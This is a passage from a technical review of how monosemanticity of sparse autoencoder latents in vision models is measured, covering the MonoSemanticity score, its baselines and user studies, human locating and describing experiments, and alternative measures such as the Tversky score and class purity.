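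Papers also differ in how they treat latents without a usable score. The algorithm in *MonoLoss* by Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues returns 0 when no pair has any weight, while Filus and Pokuciński average only over latents with non-zero scores. In one of their BLIP2 SAEs, 12% of the latents never fired during training, so counting these as zeros would lower the SAE's mean score by 12%. Pach and colleagues also seem to leave such latents out. The lowest score under CLIP in any of their widest SAEs is 0.06, even though some latents in those SAEs must fire on fewer than two images.

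The comparison between Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs also depends partly on whether one compares mean or best scores. With DINOv2 as the scoring encoder, Matryoshka has the higher mean in 25 of the 30 combinations of layer and width and ties in four. It has the lower mean only in layer 23 at an expansion factor of 64 (0.12 against 0.17). At that width, both types have a best score of 1.00 in every layer. In layer 11 at an expansion factor of 16, however, Matryoshka has the slightly lower best score (0.89 against 0.90).

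The Matryoshka SAE with the low mean in layer 23 may have trained badly. It uses about 25 latents per image on unseen pictures instead of the intended 20, more than any of the other 59 SAEs. Its R² is also slightly lower than that of the Matryoshka SAE a quarter of its width, whereas R² kept rising with width for the other SAEs in the late layers. But a single bad SAE can't explain the result under CLIP, where BatchTopK is ahead at this width in all five layers.

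### Fewer latents per image

The sparsity limit K affects the mean more than width does. Pach and colleagues varied K for Matryoshka SAEs on the last layer. They give the expansion factor as 16, but their results for K = 20 match those they report elsewhere for a factor of 1, so these SAEs probably have 768 latents. The estimates below of images per latent assume 768 latents.

| K | R² | Images per latent | Mean MS | Best MS |
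|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 59 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 645 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 1,302 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 3,262 | 0.07 | 0.69 |

With K = 1, the SAE nearly sorts the images into 768 groups, one for each latent. ImageNet's validation set has 1,000 classes of 50 images, so groups of about 59 could each consist mostly of one class. Such latents get high scores, but they reproduce less than a third of the variation in CLIP's activation vectors. Pach and colleagues chose K = 20 as a compromise.

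Rarity alone doesn't explain the high mean. Latents in the widest SAE with K = 20 fire on even fewer images, about 20 each, and their mean is only 0.13. A more plausible explanation is that an image's only active latent has to represent the whole image. Images that share that latent should then look alike overall, which is what the scoring encoder measures. With twenty active latents per image, one may represent a lawn and another a blurred background, and images that share the lawn latent can differ in everything else. MS therefore gives higher scores to SAEs whose latents summarise entire images than to those whose latents describe parts.

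A strict limit can also discard information about what an image shows. Filus and Pokuciński trained linear classifiers to recognise the 100 classes of Mini-ImageNet from SAE latents. For BatchTopK SAEs on CLIP with an expansion factor of 8, accuracy was 56% with K = 10 and 88% with K = 64, compared with 90% for the original CLIP embeddings. The loss was much smaller for DINOv3, with 90% accuracy at K = 10 and 92% at K = 64.

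### Strong and weak activations

A score based on a latent's sixteen top images describes only its strongest activations, but many latents become less coherent as their activation weakens. In *MonoLoss*, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues sorted the images that activate each latent from strongest to weakest and showed five each from the top, middle and bottom. In an ordinary 8,192-latent BatchTopK SAE on CLIP, the strongest images for latent 6453 show polar bears and ice, while the weaker ones include sports and food. Another latent responds most strongly to surgeons and operating rooms, and more weakly to shoes, X-rays and soccer.

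These latents rank 426th and 392nd by MS, which puts both in the top 6% of the SAE, so a high rank doesn't guarantee coherence over the whole range. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues chose the examples to show the benefits of a new training method, so these two may be less coherent than most latents with similar ranks.

The same tendency appears across all active latents. Class purity is the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most frequent class. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues computed it with every activating image counted equally, then with each image weighted by its activation. For ordinary BatchTopK SAEs, weighting raised average purity from 0.14 to 0.22 on CLIP and from 0.15 to 0.33 on a vision transformer trained with class labels. Weighting raised the average for all twelve combinations of model and SAE type, so a latent's main class generally accounts for a larger share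 of its activation than of its activating images.

MS lies between a top-image score and one that counts every activating image equally. Suppose a latent fires at full strength on 20 koala images and at a tenth of that strength on 200 unrelated ones. The similarity is again 0.8 for koala pairs and 0.01 for all other pairs.

| Images included | Weighting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Top 16 | equal | 0.80 |
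| All 220 | product of activations (MS) | 0.20 |
| All 220 | equal | 0.016 |

MS reduces the influence of the weak images but does not remove it. Each pair of weak images has a weight of only 0.01, but there are 19,900 such pairs, and another 4,000 pairs combine a koala image with a weak image.

The right choice depends on how a researcher will use the latent. If any activation above 0 counts as a detection, images that activate the latent weakly matter as much as those that activate it strongly. If only activations above a higher cutoff count, the score should use that cutoff too. Filus and Pokuciński propose a score to replace MS that counts a latent as active when it exceeds its mean activation on the training images. For a rare latent, this cutoff may exclude very few images, because the mean includes all the zeros and is therefore tiny. If the latent in the example is inactive on the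 rest of a dataset of 50,000 images, its mean is 0.0008 of full strength, and all 220 images pass the cutoff.

### Which images, and how much of each

The score can miss one of a latent's meanings if the dataset has no images of it. Suppose a latent fires equally strongly on koalas and fire engines, and both are equally common. If two pictures of the same subject have a similarity of 0.8 and a koala and a fire engine have a similarity of 0.01, the latent scores about 0.40. On iNaturalist, which contains photographs of living things, it would score 0.80, the same as a latent for koalas alone. A narrow dataset also raises the baseline. If every image showed a koala, with a similarity of 0.8 between every pair, every latent would score 0.8 regardless of its activations.

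How rare a latent is also depends on the dataset. More than 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so a latent for dogs in general could fire on more than 5,000 validation images, while one for koalas would fire on about 50. In a collection of street photographs, the koala latent might fire too rarely to get a score. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues report MS on both ImageNet and the more varied OpenImages, which gives some protection against results that hold for only one dataset.

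Cropping each image to the region where a latent fires removes most of the background from the comparison. A latent for clocks should then score higher, because the kitchens and railway stations around the clocks are gone. The score should fall for a latent that responds to skis in some pictures and snowy trees in others, since the crops leave out the winter slopes those pictures share. Random crops may also be more or less alike than random photographs. For example, one small crop of sky may look much like another, and the same is true of grass. A score on crops therefore needs a baseline from crops of the same size and shouldn't be compared directly with a score on whole images.

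When a latent has a separate activation for each part of an image, researchers who compare whole images must combine these activations into one number. Benson and colleagues average over the 4,096 pixels of each satellite patch. A road latent that fires at full strength (1) on 41 of those pixels averages only 0.01, while a forest latent that fires at full strength on every pixel averages 1. Averaging gives more weight to patches where the concept covers more area. Using the strongest pixel instead would give both patches the same weight, but a single mistaken pixel could then give a patch full weight.

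### What to report with the score

A score is easier to interpret next to the baseline for the same images, crops and encoder. The number of images on which each latent fires, or the effective number n*, would show whether the score is based on a few images or thousands. For neurons and other dense features, n* would also show when the score includes nearly the whole dataset.

A more exact comparison would shuffle each feature's activations among the images and compute MS again. The shuffled scores show what a feature with the same pattern of strong and weak activations would get if that pattern were unrelated to the images' content. Gupta and Kumar do something related when they calibrate the component scores of their Polysemanticity Index against chance. With the single-pass formula, a hundred shuffles of 50,000 images would take about a minute and a half. Shuffling would not reveal near-duplicates,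 because two copies of one photograph score far above chance, so the number of images is still needed.

For a whole SAE, *What's in an Earth Embedding?* reports both the mean and the maximum score, which is better than either alone. Pach and colleagues also plot the scores of all latents in decreasing order, so readers can see how many score well. For very wide SAEs, splitting that plot by the number of activating images would show whether the mean falls from 0.23 to 0.13 because of latents that fire on a handful of images, or because the more active latents have also become less coherent.

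## Do people agree with the scores?

Pach and colleagues checked the MonoSemanticity score (MS) against human judgement by asking people which of two features had the more similar images. People usually chose the feature with the higher score, and always did when the scores were furthest apart. But judging whether images look alike is easier than understanding what a feature responds to. Other researchers have tested that understanding by asking people to predict which new image activates a feature, point to where the feature fires, or describe the feature.

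### A thousand pairs of features

The user study covered 1,000 pairs of features. For each pair, three Mechanical Turk workers saw two grids, each showing the sixteen images that most activated one of the features. They answered "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?", and the majority answer counted. The preprint reports that 71 workers gave between 1 and 205 answers each. They earned two cents per answer, so the 3,000 answers cost about $60.

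Pach and colleagues drew the features at random from four sources: the neurons in CLIP's last layer, a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE trained on that layer, and a BatchTopK SAE trained on the last layer of SigLIP. They balanced the pairs so that small and large differences in MS were about equally common. The table groups the pairs by their difference in MS under DINOv2 and gives the share of pairs in which the majority chose the higher-scoring feature.

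| Difference in MS (DINOv2) | Pairs | Agreement with DINOv2 scores | Agreement with CLIP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 126 | 56% | 60% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 134 | 66% | 66% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 116 | 71% | 74% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 125 | 81% | 82% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 116 | 85% | 87% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 114 | 93% | 87% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 122 | 94% | 94% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 84 | 96% | 96% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 63 | 100% | 100% |

The preprint's text gives 79.0% agreement overall and 93.5% for the largest differences, but this table shows 100% for the largest differences. The NeurIPS version gives 82.8% overall and 100.0% for the largest differences, so the 93.5% was probably a mistake. The 82.8% average gives equal weight to every difference between 0 and 0.9. Counting each of the 1,000 pairs once gives about 81% for both DINOv2 and CLIP.

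With 126 pairs, 56% is not clearly different from the 50% expected by chance. A result of 63 agreements out of 63 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 95%.

People agree with CLIP's scores at much smaller score differences than with DINOv2's. When Pach and colleagues group the pairs by their difference under CLIP, agreement with CLIP is 55% below 0.1, 81% between 0.1 and 0.2, and 93% between 0.2 and 0.3. Agreement with DINOv2 reaches 93% only when the difference is at least 0.5. One would expect this because CLIP's higher baseline leaves its scores about half as much room to differ.

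The study doesn't show which of the two encoders matches human judgments of images more closely. Their overall results are too close, and on most pairs with a large difference, both encoders give the same feature the higher score. The pairs they rank differently would be more informative, and anyone can find them in the released benchmark data.

### Easy and hard comparisons

The overall figure depends heavily on how Pach and colleagues balanced the pairs. Half of their pairs differ by more than 0.4, but few random pairs of latents would. In the BatchTopK SAE used in the study, the average latent scores 0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the scores follow an exponential distribution with that spread, so that most latents score low and a few score high, about 44% of random pairs differ by less than 0.1 and only about 10% by more than 0.4. With the agreement rates in the table, people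 would agree with MS on about 66% of these pairs. A normal distribution with the same spread gives 68%, so about two-thirds is a better estimate of agreement for two latents picked at random from one SAE.

The same table helps to interpret the main finding about SAEs, that latents are more monosemantic than neurons. Under DINOv2, the average latent scores about 0.18 higher than the average neuron. For differences of that size, people agreed with the score 66% of the time. The finding still holds, but a 14-fold ratio makes the difference sound far more obvious than it was to the people looking at the pictures.

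Taking the majority of three answers also raises agreement. If each worker independently picks the higher-scoring feature with probability p, the majority picks it with probability 3p² − 2p³, so 81% agreement corresponds to a p of 0.72. Some of the remaining disagreement could come from careless answers rather than faults in MS, which makes the near-perfect agreement at large differences more convincing. The benchmark records only the majority's choice, so it doesn't show whether disagreement comes from careless workers or ambiguous pairs.

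None of this tests whether a feature has one meaning over its whole range, because the workers saw only the sixteen top images, whereas MS also takes weaker activations into account. The earlier latent that fires strongly on 20 koala images and weakly on 200 unrelated ones has an MS of 0.20, but the workers would see only koalas. They would probably prefer it to a latent that has an MS of 0.5 but more varied top images. The study would count that answer as a disagreement with MS, even though the lower score comes from weak activations the workers never saw.

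The question the workers answered also favours narrow concepts, as MS does. Someone choosing between a grid of koalas and a grid of assorted animals will say that the koalas look more similar, and the study counts this as agreement with MS. The workers couldn't say that each grid showed a single concept. Pach and colleagues conclude that MS aligns well with human perception of similarity, which is a fair description of what they tested, but this doesn't show that MS aligns with human judgements of monosemanticity.

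### Choosing between two new images

An older line of experiments tests whether people can predict how a feature responds to images they haven't seen. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual form of the task. A participant sees some images that activate a neuron strongly and others that activate it weakly, then has to say which of two new images also activates it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Photographs helped participants more than synthetic images optimised to activate the neuron.

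Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the task to compare nine models in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They tested 80 features per model. According to Colin and colleagues, who review this work, the three researchers concluded that more capable models are not necessarily easier to interpret.

A year later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a measure of how similar two images look, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). Like MS, their method uses a computed similarity in place of a person's judgement, but the two-choice task measures how predictable a neuron's responses are. A neuron does well if the images that strongly activate it resemble each other and differ from images that don't. A latent for animals gets a low MS but could pass this test easily, because a new picture of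 an animal is likely to look more like a varied set of animals than a picture of a fire engine does.

Colin and colleagues report that the automatic measure correlates with the human results. They add that the differences between models come mainly from a minority of neurons that are very hard to interpret, which the 2024 paper links to superposition. Two models whose typical neurons are similar can therefore have different average scores.

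But a participant can choose the right image without understanding the neuron. Colin and colleagues give an example in which the weakly activating images suggest corn. If one of the two new images also shows corn, the participant can infer that it is probably wrong and choose the other.

A control experiment tested how much this matters. It used two models from the 2023 study, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, and replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of each feature's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images carry almost no information about the feature, so a participant who relied on them would score 50%. Participants scored 60% on ResNet-50 and 53% on ViT-B/32.

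The original study found ResNet-50 slightly easier to interpret than ViT-B/32, with 83% correct answers against 80%. Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses when they subtract each model's control result, because ViT-B/32 is then 27 percentage points above its control and ResNet-50 is 23 points above.

That conclusion depends on subtraction being the right correction, and there is a good argument for a different one. Suppose participants understand a share k of the features and always answer correctly on those, while on the rest they are right with probability c, the control result. Their accuracy is k + (1 − k)c, so

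k = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

This has the same form as the rescaling that put CLIP and DINOv2 scores on a common scale. It gives (0.83 − 0.60)/0.40, or 0.575, for ResNet-50 and (0.80 − 0.53)/0.47, or 0.574, for ViT-B/32. By this calculation the two networks are tied, so the ranking disappears instead of reversing. The control is still a serious problem for the two-choice task, because the three-point difference between the networks' scores is smaller than the seven-point difference between their control results. The automatic version may have the same problem, since a program that compares images can also rule out the corn.

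### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants can't solve by ruling out a wrong image. In both, participants first study a feature's top-activating images and heatmaps. In the locating task, they then click on the place in a new photograph where the feature should fire. In the describing task, they write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence in it from 1 to 5.

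Colin and colleagues studied six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned from class labels. The other four are DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, which they call foundation models. They trained a TopK SAE with an expansion factor of 10 on the patch vectors of each model's final representation. To choose which latents to test, they used the same set of ImageNet photographs for every model and picked the latents that contributed most to a linear classifier's prediction for each photograph. They estimated a latent's contribution as its activation times the classifier's sensitivity to it. They left out latents that fire on most images, which left between 545 (CLIP) and 1,305 (ViT-B) latents per model.

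These choices make the comparison between models fairer than picking latents at random would, since all the latents do a similar job on the same photographs. They also exclude latents that matter little for recognising ImageNet's classes, and the dense ones that would get the lowest MS scores.

A pilot with 80 DINOv2 neurons showed that testing many features was better than testing a few thoroughly. The estimated average for the model had a standard deviation of 0.014 with full data on only 30 neurons, and 0.038 with a single answer for each of the 80 neurons. Broad coverage gives reliable averages for models, but results for individual features remain noisy, so checking MS for individual latents would require more answers per latent than this study collected.

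Of the roughly 440 recruits, 377 passed the quality checks, which included getting all four attention tests right. They supplied about 13,400 usable responses.

To score a click, Colin and colleagues look up the heatmap's value at that point and compute p, the share of pixels with a lower value. They then compare it with p_μ, the same share for the heatmap's average value:

s = 0.5 × p / p_μ, if p < p_μ
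s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

A click scores 0.5 on a pixel of average heat and 1 on the hottest pixel. Suppose the clicked pixel is hotter than 90% of the image. The click scores 0.875 if the average heat lies at the 60th percentile, but only 0.75 if the feature is more compact and the average lies at the 80th percentile.

In both cases, random clicking would score below the 0.5 that Colin and colleagues describe as the chance level. A random click falls below the average with probability p_μ and then scores 0.25 on average. Otherwise it scores 0.75 on average. The expected score is therefore 0.75 − 0.5p_μ, which is 0.45 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. People who haven't understood a feature don't click at random either. Many would click on the main object, where the feature often fires.

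The table gives each model's median scores, with clicks on a scale from 0 to 100. The second locating column uses the same clicks but a different method for computing the heatmaps.

| Model | Locating | Locating, other heatmaps | Describing | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
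| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beats all four foundation models on both tasks. This is the fairest comparison because all the models in it are the same size. ViT-S also has higher medians than all four, but it leads CLIP and DINOv3 by less than one point on the locating task.

The size of ViT-B's lead in locating depends on the method used to make the heatmaps. The main results use RISE, which hides random parts of an image to see which ones the activation depends on. With a second method, HSIC, the lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S falls behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. SigLIP and DINOv2 stay at the bottom. The evidence that people find DINOv2's and SigLIP's features harder to locate is therefore stronger than the evidence that they find all foundation models' features harder.

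Colin and colleagues suggest that the foundation models do worse because they may develop "superhuman" features, which are useful for the task but make little sense to a person. The test may also favour models trained on ImageNet labels or similar ones. All the photographs come from ImageNet, and the study selects latents by how much they help to recognise its classes. Training on such labels encourages features that match whole nameable objects. CLIP and DINOv2 were trained differently, and they might do better in a test built around street scenes or written signs.

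### CLIP as the judge of descriptions

Colin and colleagues use CLIP to measure how well a description matches the images. They crop a 96 by 96 pixel square around the point of strongest activation in each of the nine top images, embed the squares with CLIP's image encoder and the description with its text encoder, and average the nine cosine similarities between the description and the squares. The last step of the human experiment is therefore the same kind of calculation as the scores it might be used to check.

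Scores fall in a narrow range, from about 0.13 to 0.35. CLIP tends to keep images and texts in separate parts of its embedding space, so even a good description scores far below 1. A description paired with images of a different feature averages 0.19, and the medians for the six models run from 0.253 to 0.274. Pach and colleagues, also using CLIP, found that an ImageNet photograph and its correct class name had an average similarity of 0.283, with a standard deviation of 0.034. That standard deviation is larger than the 0.021 spread between the models' medians. The differences between the models show up only in medians over hundreds of descriptions.

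Small changes in wording can also move a score by more than the whole spread. In one of Colin and colleagues' examples, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both score 0.312 on the whole image. On the cropped region, "stingray" scores 0.261 and the more specific description scores 0.290. Cropping was meant to reward this kind of precision, but it also makes a score depend partly on how much detail a participant wrote.

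The scores might also be biased towards CLIP's features, because the encoder used to compute them, CLIP ViT-B/16, is one of the six models under study. To check this, Colin and colleagues rescored all 4,470 descriptions with six other encoders trained on images and text. The two supervised models ranked highest and SigLIP ranked last with all seven encoders, including SigLIP itself, so SigLIP shows no sign of bias towards its own features. CLIP's third place is less secure. CLIP is level with DINOv2 when SigLIP is used for scoring, and fifth, well behind both DINO models, when BLIP is used.

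The other encoders' scores for individual descriptions correlate fairly well with CLIP's. The correlations range from 0.74 to 0.94 in the text but from 0.70 to 0.91 in the table, with BLIP lowest. By either set of numbers, the encoders agree much more on how the models rank than on which descriptions are good.

This check can't rule out a weakness that all the judges share. All seven learned from images paired with text, and CLIP at least has trouble with orientation and with attaching properties to the right objects. Suppose a feature detects dogs facing left, and a participant writes exactly that. A judge that barely distinguishes left from right would give "a dog" almost the same score. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that an external judge brings its own biases, but argue that using the same judge for every model holds those biases constant. Constant biases make the comparison fair only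 if the models have similar kinds of features. If DINOv2 has more features for orientation or layout than a supervised model does, the same bias will count against it more often.

The clicks don't have this problem, because scoring them doesn't involve a text encoder, and they rank the models in much the same way (the correlation between the two tasks is 0.84). Colin and colleagues also compare different people's descriptions of a feature with one another, which avoids matching text with images too.

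### Confidence without understanding

Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5. Yet they located these features less accurately than any other model's, and described them less accurately than any except SigLIP's. This shows that people can feel sure about a feature and be wrong about it, though the contrast is modest because average confidence ranged only from 3.38 to 3.68 across models.

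This matters for the MS user study, because the Mechanical Turk workers reported their impressions and nobody tested whether they were correct. A grid of sixteen pictures may look "focused on the same thing" while the feature responds to something else the pictures share. For example, the workers would probably say that the earlier latent for skis and snowy trees focuses on winter sports. If asked to locate what the latent responds to, they would probably click on the skier and sometimes be wrong.

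Pach and colleagues didn't test whether people understand the features they scored, and Colin and colleagues didn't compute MS for the features they tested. To compare MS with understanding directly, researchers could take latents with a wide range of scores and test whether people describe or locate the high-scoring ones more accurately. The locating task would require latents trained on patch vectors. Matching the latents for how often they fire would also help, because MS is unreliable for latents that rarely fire.

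### Which models have understandable features?

Colin and colleagues also compared the six models to find properties that go along with understandable features. One property is locality, which they measure from the heatmaps on a scale from 0 (the heat is spread evenly) to 1 (it is all on one pixel). Across the models, locality has a correlation of 0.91 with the results for locating and 0.99 with the results for describing. Participants can see what to look at when the highlighted region is compact, rather than having to work out what large parts of several pictures have in common.

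The other property is agreement with people about broad similarity. Researchers measure this by asking people which of three images is the odd one out. A coarse comparison might involve a buffalo, a spider and some grass, while a fine one might involve closely related butterflies. On the THINGS dataset, agreement with people's coarse judgements correlates at 0.84 with locating and 0.85 with describing. For fine judgements, the correlations range from −0.47 to 0.26, depending on the dataset, and none is statistically significant.

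Colin and colleagues think this means that features are easier to understand when a model organises the world into the same broad categories as people. This is plausible and fits the fact that most of the study's participants would naturally describe a feature by naming a kind of thing. But Colin and colleagues measured agreement with people in the models that supplied the features, so the result doesn't show that an encoder with better coarse agreement would give better MS scores, although that would be worth testing.

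Six models are very few for a correlation analysis. Colin and colleagues report more than thirty correlations, so one or two should pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. On a second dataset, the correlations with coarse agreement are weaker (0.71 for locating and 0.60 for describing) and not significant. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that locality and coarse agreement may vary together, in which case six models cannot show which one matters.

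The paper calls these Spearman correlations, which compare only the ranking of the models, but neither 0.91 nor 0.99 can come from ranking six models by locality without ties. The highest possible values are 1, 0.943, 0.886 and 0.829. The reported figures may be ordinary correlations, which use the scores themselves and can change a great deal because of a single unusual model. For true rank correlations, an exact test with six models requires at least 0.886 for significance at the 5% level, and the results for coarse agreement would fall just short of that.

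The small number of models also weakens the claim that interpretability is unrelated to capability. The correlation between describing and ImageNet accuracy is −0.60. With six models, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.95 to 0.41, which includes both a strong trade-off and a modest benefit. The correlation between describing and image segmentation is −0.77. Neither correlation is statistically significant, but that is far from showing that there is no relationship.

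DINOv3 and its predecessor, DINOv2, have similar training, but DINOv3's objective explicitly encourages local features, so comparing them is more informative than another correlation. Participants located DINOv3's features much better than DINOv2's, with a median of 79.6 against 71.0, and the advantage is nearly as large with the other heatmaps. Their descriptions of DINOv3's features were hardly any better, at 0.260 against 0.259. The models also differ in other ways, including patch size, but encouraging local features seems to have made it easier to see where a feature fires, but not to describe it.

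## Do other automatic measures reach the same conclusions?

The main finding from the MonoSemanticity score (MS) is that SAE latents are far more monosemantic than CLIP's original neurons. That difference almost disappears under WinRate, a measure based only on each feature's top-activating images. Yan and colleagues match each pair of a feature's top images with a pair of random images, and WinRate is the share of matches in which the top pair is more similar. It is about 50% for a feature whose top images are no more alike than random ones. With a vision transformer trained on ImageNet as the scoring encoder, the neurons in CLIP's final embedding average 65.2% and SAE latents average 66.7%.

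The WinRate excludes the weakly activating images that lower a CLIP neuron's MS to the baseline. The small gap it finds between neurons and SAE latents is therefore consistent with the suspicion that much of the SAE's advantage under MS comes from sparsity.

The comparison also has weaknesses. The SAE has only 1,024 latents, and Yan and colleagues trained it to rebuild caption embeddings as well as image embeddings, which may have made it worse at images. On captions, its latents score below CLIP's own neurons (54.0% against 59.4%). Another small network, trained on top of CLIP to match images with captions using only non-negative outputs, reached 72.7% on images. So some features do have clearly more coherent top images than CLIP's neurons, but this SAE did not find many of them.

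### Latents that fire together

The Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS), which Filus and Pokuciński proposed in 2026, needs no scoring encoder. It describes each image by the set of SAE latents active on it. A latent scores well if the images that activate it also have many other latents in common. The name refers to Amos Tversky's 1977 theory that people judge similarity by weighing the features two things share against the features only one has.

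To compute TMS, one first decides which latents count as active on each image, using each latent's mean activation on the training images as the cutoff. The similarity of two images with sets B₁ and B₂ is then the Jaccard index, the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either:

J = |B₁ ∩ B₂| / |B₁ ∪ B₂|

A latent's score is the average of J over pairs of images that activate it. Filus and Pokuciński sample at most 1,000 pairs per latent. In the SAE they used to check the effect of sample size, the average score was 0.084 whether they sampled 50 pairs or 5,000.

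Suppose an SAE has the following active latents on four images. (The names are for convenience, since an SAE's latents have none.)

| Image | Active latents |
|---|---|
| Koala 1 | koala, fur, leaves, mixed |
| Koala 2 | koala, fur, leaves, sky |
| Koala 3 | koala, fur, sky, grass |
| Fire engine | red, wheels, road, mixed |

Koalas 1 and 2 share three latents out of five, so J is 0.60. J is also 0.60 for koalas 2 and 3, but it is 2/6, or 0.33, for koalas 1 and 3. The koala latent's score is the average of these three values, 0.51. The mixed latent fires on koala 1 and the fire engine, which share no other latent, so it scores 1/7, or 0.14.

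Filus and Pokuciński trained 18 SAEs on each of three models and compared how TMS and MS rank the latents within each SAE. For DINOv3, the rank correlation is above 0.75 in 16 of the 18 SAEs. The correlation ranges from 0.62 to 0.82 for BLIP2 and from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP.

Some of this agreement follows from how the two measures are computed. Two images with many latents in common have similar rebuilt embeddings and, if the SAE is accurate, similar original ones. Filus and Pokuciński computed MS from those original embeddings, because they used each model as the scoring encoder for its own SAEs. The correlation shows that TMS can approximate MS without comparing embeddings directly, but not that either measure finds latents with one meaning. Comparing TMS with MS under an unrelated encoder, or with human judgements, would be a stronger test.

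The results for CLIP partly fit this explanation. In its TopK SAEs, the correlation rises from about 0.5 with K = 10 to about 0.8 with K = 64, and R² rises from about 0.7 to 0.9. But accuracy can't be the only factor. BLIP2's BatchTopK SAEs with K = 10 have an R² of only 0.62 to 0.64, yet their correlations are about 0.8.

Filus and Pokuciński attribute the weaker correlations for CLIP to its anisotropy, but another of their results suggests a different cause. They also correlated TMS with the variance of the embeddings of the images that activate each latent. For embeddings of length 1, this variance is 1 minus the squared length of their average. MS is close to the squared length of a weighted average, so the variance is close to 1 minus a version of MS that counts every active image equally. In CLIP's TopK SAEs with K = 10, TMS has a correlation of −0.74 to −0.81 with the variance, but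 only 0.47 to 0.54 with MS. Both comparisons use the same anisotropic embeddings, so the difference is more likely to come from the weighting, since TMS and the variance, unlike MS, ignore how strongly a latent fires once it passes the cutoff.

The models also rank differently under the two measures. When each model scores its own SAEs, CLIP has the highest average MS in all 18 settings. Under TMS, CLIP is highest in 13 settings and BLIP2 in five, and the gaps between the models are smaller. This fits the view that CLIP's raw MS is high partly because of its baseline. But TMS isn't a neutral scale for comparing models either, because it also depends on how many latents are active per image.

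If two images each activate exactly K latents and share only the one being scored, J is 1/(2K − 1), which is 0.053 for K = 10 and 0.008 for K = 64. If they share four latents, J is 0.25 for K = 10 and 0.03 for K = 64. Filus and Pokuciński find that TopK SAEs with K = 10 have much higher TMS than those with larger K. Pach and colleagues found the same trend with MS, but at least some of the increase in TMS could come from the effect of K on J.

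BatchTopK SAEs have lower TMS, and K makes less difference to it. Set size may explain this as well, because these SAEs aren't limited to K active latents on new images. According to Filus and Pokuciński's sparsity figures, the BatchTopK CLIP SAEs trained with K = 10 have roughly 40 to 80 active latents per test image. The TMS averages for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs also cover very different shares of the latents. In the widest CLIP SAEs with K = 10, only 677 of the 4,096 latents are active on any test image in the TopK version, compared with 4,080 in the BatchTopK version.

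TMS also favours SAEs that split one concept among several latents. Suppose each koala picture activates ten latents. If one of them stands for koalas and the other nine differ from picture to picture, the koala latent scores 1/19, or 0.05. If five latents always fire together on koalas and the other five differ, each of the five scores 5/15, or 0.33. The five latents are no more specific than the single one, but they score more than six times as high on the same pictures.

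### Class labels

If a dataset has labels, one can measure the share of a feature's images that belong to the most common class among them. Class purity, which Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues report alongside MS, counts all the activating images. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, count only the top-activating ones and call the result semantic consistency. They apply it to SAEs on a small convolutional network trained on 100 ImageNet classes.

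Both measures avoid the biases of a scoring encoder. For example, dogs facing left and dogs facing right count as the same class wherever an encoder places them. But the labels bias both measures towards features that match the dataset's classes. The table compares class purity with average similarity for the invented latents used earlier, treating each species as a class and fire engines as another.

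| What the latent fires on | Average similarity | Class purity |
|---|---|---|
| Koalas | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Four species of marsupial | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Koalas and fire engines | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Ten varied species of animal | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Class purity ranks the mixed latent above the one for marsupials, while average similarity narrowly ranks them the other way. Class purity treats a wombat and a koala as no more alike than a fire engine and a koala. If each of ImageNet's many dog breeds is its own class, a perfect latent for dogs would have a purity below 0.01. Merging the breeds into one class would raise its purity to 1. A latent for ocean blue would score badly with either set of labels, because blue things belong to many classes.

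Class purity also depends on how often a latent fires. With 50 validation images per class, a latent that fires on 326 images can't have a purity above about 0.15. A neuron that is active on every image has a purity of 0.001, whatever its top images show. As with MS, sparse latents would score higher than dense neurons on class purity even if their top images were equally coherent. Semantic consistency doesn't have this problem as long as the number of top images doesn't exceed the number of images in a class.

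Filus and Pokuciński describe two further scores that use labels. The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) measures how much removing or adding features changes a classifier's ability to recognise a concept. If a single latent carries all the information about koalas, removing it should make the classifier much worse at recognising them. If two latents carry the same information, removing one may have very little effect, even if each responds only to koalas.

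The other score compares a feature's activations on different concepts using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. For distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of two distributions' probabilities. With base-2 logarithms, JSD is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If a latent is always active on koalas and never on trucks, its activations on the two classes have a divergence of 1. If a latent responds to blue, and blue is equally common in pictures of boats and butterflies, the divergence between those two classes is about 0.

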